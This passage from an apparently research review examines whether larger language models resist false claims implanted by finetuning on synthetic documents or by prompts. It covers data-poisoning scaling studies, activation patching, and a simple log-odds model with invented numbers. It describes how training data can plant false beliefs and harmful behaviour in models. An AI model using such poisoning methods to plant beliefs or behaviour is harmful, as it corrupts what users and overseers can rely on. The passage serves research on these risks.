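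Larger models did not consistently resist false claims better. The rates of wrong answers varied little between models, even though the largest had 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the highest rate, about 64 per cent, came from the 7-billion-parameter model. When true and false texts were equally common, models of every size gave the chosen wrong answer only about 30 per cent of the time. This may be because their original training already favoured the correct answers.

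Models tended to keep favouring the correct answer through a long stretch of training and then switch abruptly. When all the texts were false, the average preference began to shift visibly after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. The plateau before a switch may reflect resistance, or it may hide a steady weakening of the correct answer if the model simply gives whichever answer is stronger at the time.

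The logit lens suggests that the training overrode some correct answers without erasing them. For many questions, the wrong answer overtook the correct one only in the last third of the network. On the question about the fastest animal, "cheetah" stayed ahead of "tiger" until layer 26, but on a question about the zebra and the okapi, the wrong answer was already ahead by layer 9. However, readings from early layers are less reliable.

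Churina and colleagues then copied activations from an undamaged model into the altered one at the end of the prompt. This restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8 per cent of cases. Copying worked best in the last layers, which they take as a sign that the false preference is located there. The method partly explains this result, because the activations at the end of the last layer already contain most of the undamaged model's answer. Copying had a larger effect in the 3-billion-parameter model than in the smallest one. But the more strongly a model preferred the falsehood, the less copying helped, and this relationship was stronger in the larger model (a correlation of −0.74, compared with −0.58). Churina and colleagues suggest that greater capacity stabilises whichever belief becomes dominant, true or false, though two model sizes from one family are limited evidence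 for this.

The training damaged the models in other ways. Early in training, models asked to justify a wrong answer gave fluent but false explanations, such as that helium has four protons. Later, they still gave the wrong answers but justified them with repetitive fragments, and their scores on a test of common sense fell sharply. The later results are therefore a poor guide to belief, because believing a claim should include being able to reason from it.

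### Learning bad behaviour and contrary answers

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that, except in the Gemma 2 family, larger models learned harmful behaviour more quickly from small amounts of harmful data. A model can learn to behave badly without accepting any false claim, so this is evidence about how quickly larger models learn from finetuning rather than about their beliefs.

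Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) studied something slightly closer to false claims in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*. They finetuned models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on about 11,000 examples, with 25% to 100% of the answers contradicting the question or the facts. The larger models learned to give contrary answers more consistently, especially in the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, which they call a "capability curse". Phi-4 Mini was the most accurate model before this training and lost the most accuracy.

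These models learned a style of answering and applied it to new questions. A model must know the truth to give its opposite reliably, so a more knowledgeable model has an advantage. It also has more accuracy to lose. Before the training, the smallest Gemma 3 model answered 42 per cent of the test questions correctly, while the 4-billion-parameter one answered 94 per cent. The result is similar to the larger Llama model's success at choosing wrong answers on request, and it doesn't show that the larger models found any particular falsehood easier to believe.

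### Problems with comparing sizes

The most serious difficulty is that larger models learn almost everything from fewer examples. Slocum and colleagues offer this as the likely reason for their result, but it also means that equal belief could conceal greater resistance. Suppose that a large model learns new true claims from half as many documents as a small one, but needs just as many documents to learn a false claim. Something in the large model is then slowing down the false claim, even though both models end up believing it equally. To detect this, one would have to teach each model matched true and false claims and compare

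discount = belief gained in the true claim − belief gained in the false claim

If larger models resisted falsehoods better, the discount would grow with size. No study of implanted facts has compared the discount across model sizes. The nearest result is Krestnikov's finding that the preference for true solutions over random errors did not grow between 418 million and 3 billion parameters.

Models in a family also seldom differ only in size. Google trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on about four times as much text as the 2-billion-parameter one. Unlike Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x22B uses only some of its weights for each token. A difference in how the two models in either pair respond to false claims might therefore come from the training text or the design rather than size. The Pythia models avoid this problem, but the largest has only 12 billion parameters, and nobody has used them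 to compare how firmly models of different sizes take in false documents.

Slocum and colleagues developed their method by repeatedly testing it on Llama 3 70B, which showed the strongest belief of the openly available models. Some of the upward trend among the Llama models may therefore come from tuning the method to the largest one. Scores on the two harder tests were sometimes about 20 per cent lower in Gemma 3 and in Qwen 3 without reasoning. But tuning can't easily explain flat or rising trends in those families, or the strong results from GPT-4.1, which was trained on conversations instead.

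The size of the LoRA correction may also matter, because a fixed rank gives a larger model more room to store a claim in absolute terms but less relative to its size. None of these problems is evidence that larger models resist false claims much better, but together they make it unsafe to conclude that larger models resist them less during training.

### Weighing a claim and rewriting knowledge

The results for prompts and training can both hold because they involve different processes. Let a(θ) be the log-odds that a model with weights θ gives the true answer rather than the false one when nothing in the prompt favours either. Let h be the pull of a false claim in the prompt. As a simplified picture,

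log-odds of the true answer = a(θ) − h

The prompt leaves a(θ) alone, so a model with a strong preference for the truth can absorb the pull and still answer correctly. Training changes a(θ) itself. If document i shifts it by sᵢ, then after n documents

a(θₙ) = a(θ₀) − (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

A large model can resist a false hint better than a small one but end up further from the truth after training on false documents, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a small model starts with log-odds of 2 for the true answer, a probability of 88 per cent, and a large one starts with 4, or 98 per cent. A false hint that lowers the log-odds by 3 reduces these probabilities to 27 and 73 per cent, so only the large model still gives the true answer. Now suppose that every 1,000 false documents lower the small model's log-odds by 1 and the large model's by 1.5, because the large one learns faster. After 2,000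 documents, the small model is at 0, where both answers are equally likely, and the large one is at 1, where the true answer is still more likely. After 4,000, both are at −2. After 10,000, the small model is at −8 and the large one at −11.

Real training would not shift a model in such even steps, because the shifts shrink once the model can predict the documents. But the example shows that a larger model could need more documents to change its answer and still end up more firmly convinced. Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents and the size of the model in separate experiments, so their results don't show whether this happens. It would be worth testing with small numbers of documents, where the resistance prediction is most likely to hold.

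A prompt also keeps a claim separate from the knowledge it contradicts, so the model can compare the two and identify the prompt as the claim's source. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, the original 8-billion-parameter Qwen model acted on a false claim in its prompt in 30 per cent of its answers, but it did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8 per cent. Its activations also contained signs of doubt about such claims, and ordinary document training on a claim removed those signs. After that training, the model has no passage to cite, and the training has altered the weights it would use to dispute the claim.

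Prompting may also affect a model's beliefs differently from training. Slocum and colleagues added a persuasive system prompt to models that had already trained on the same false claims. The prompt slightly strengthened belief in subtle claims and claims about earlier events, but it significantly reduced belief in egregious ones, which would be unexpected if it simply added more of the same evidence. One possible reason is that the model compares an openly stated absurd claim with what remains of its older knowledge. This would fit the earlier result in which a model used the inverse cube law but rejected it when asked to judge it.

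Sutradhar and Roger expect that false beliefs could become harder to install in more capable models, which have firmer prior knowledge and may be better at noticing when a claim conflicts with it. The evidence that larger models resist false claims better is strongest for claims in the prompt, which is where their method puts them, but they tested it only on models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For claims that models learn only from training data, results for models with up to 72 billion parameters and for the GPT-4.1 series show no such advantage so far.
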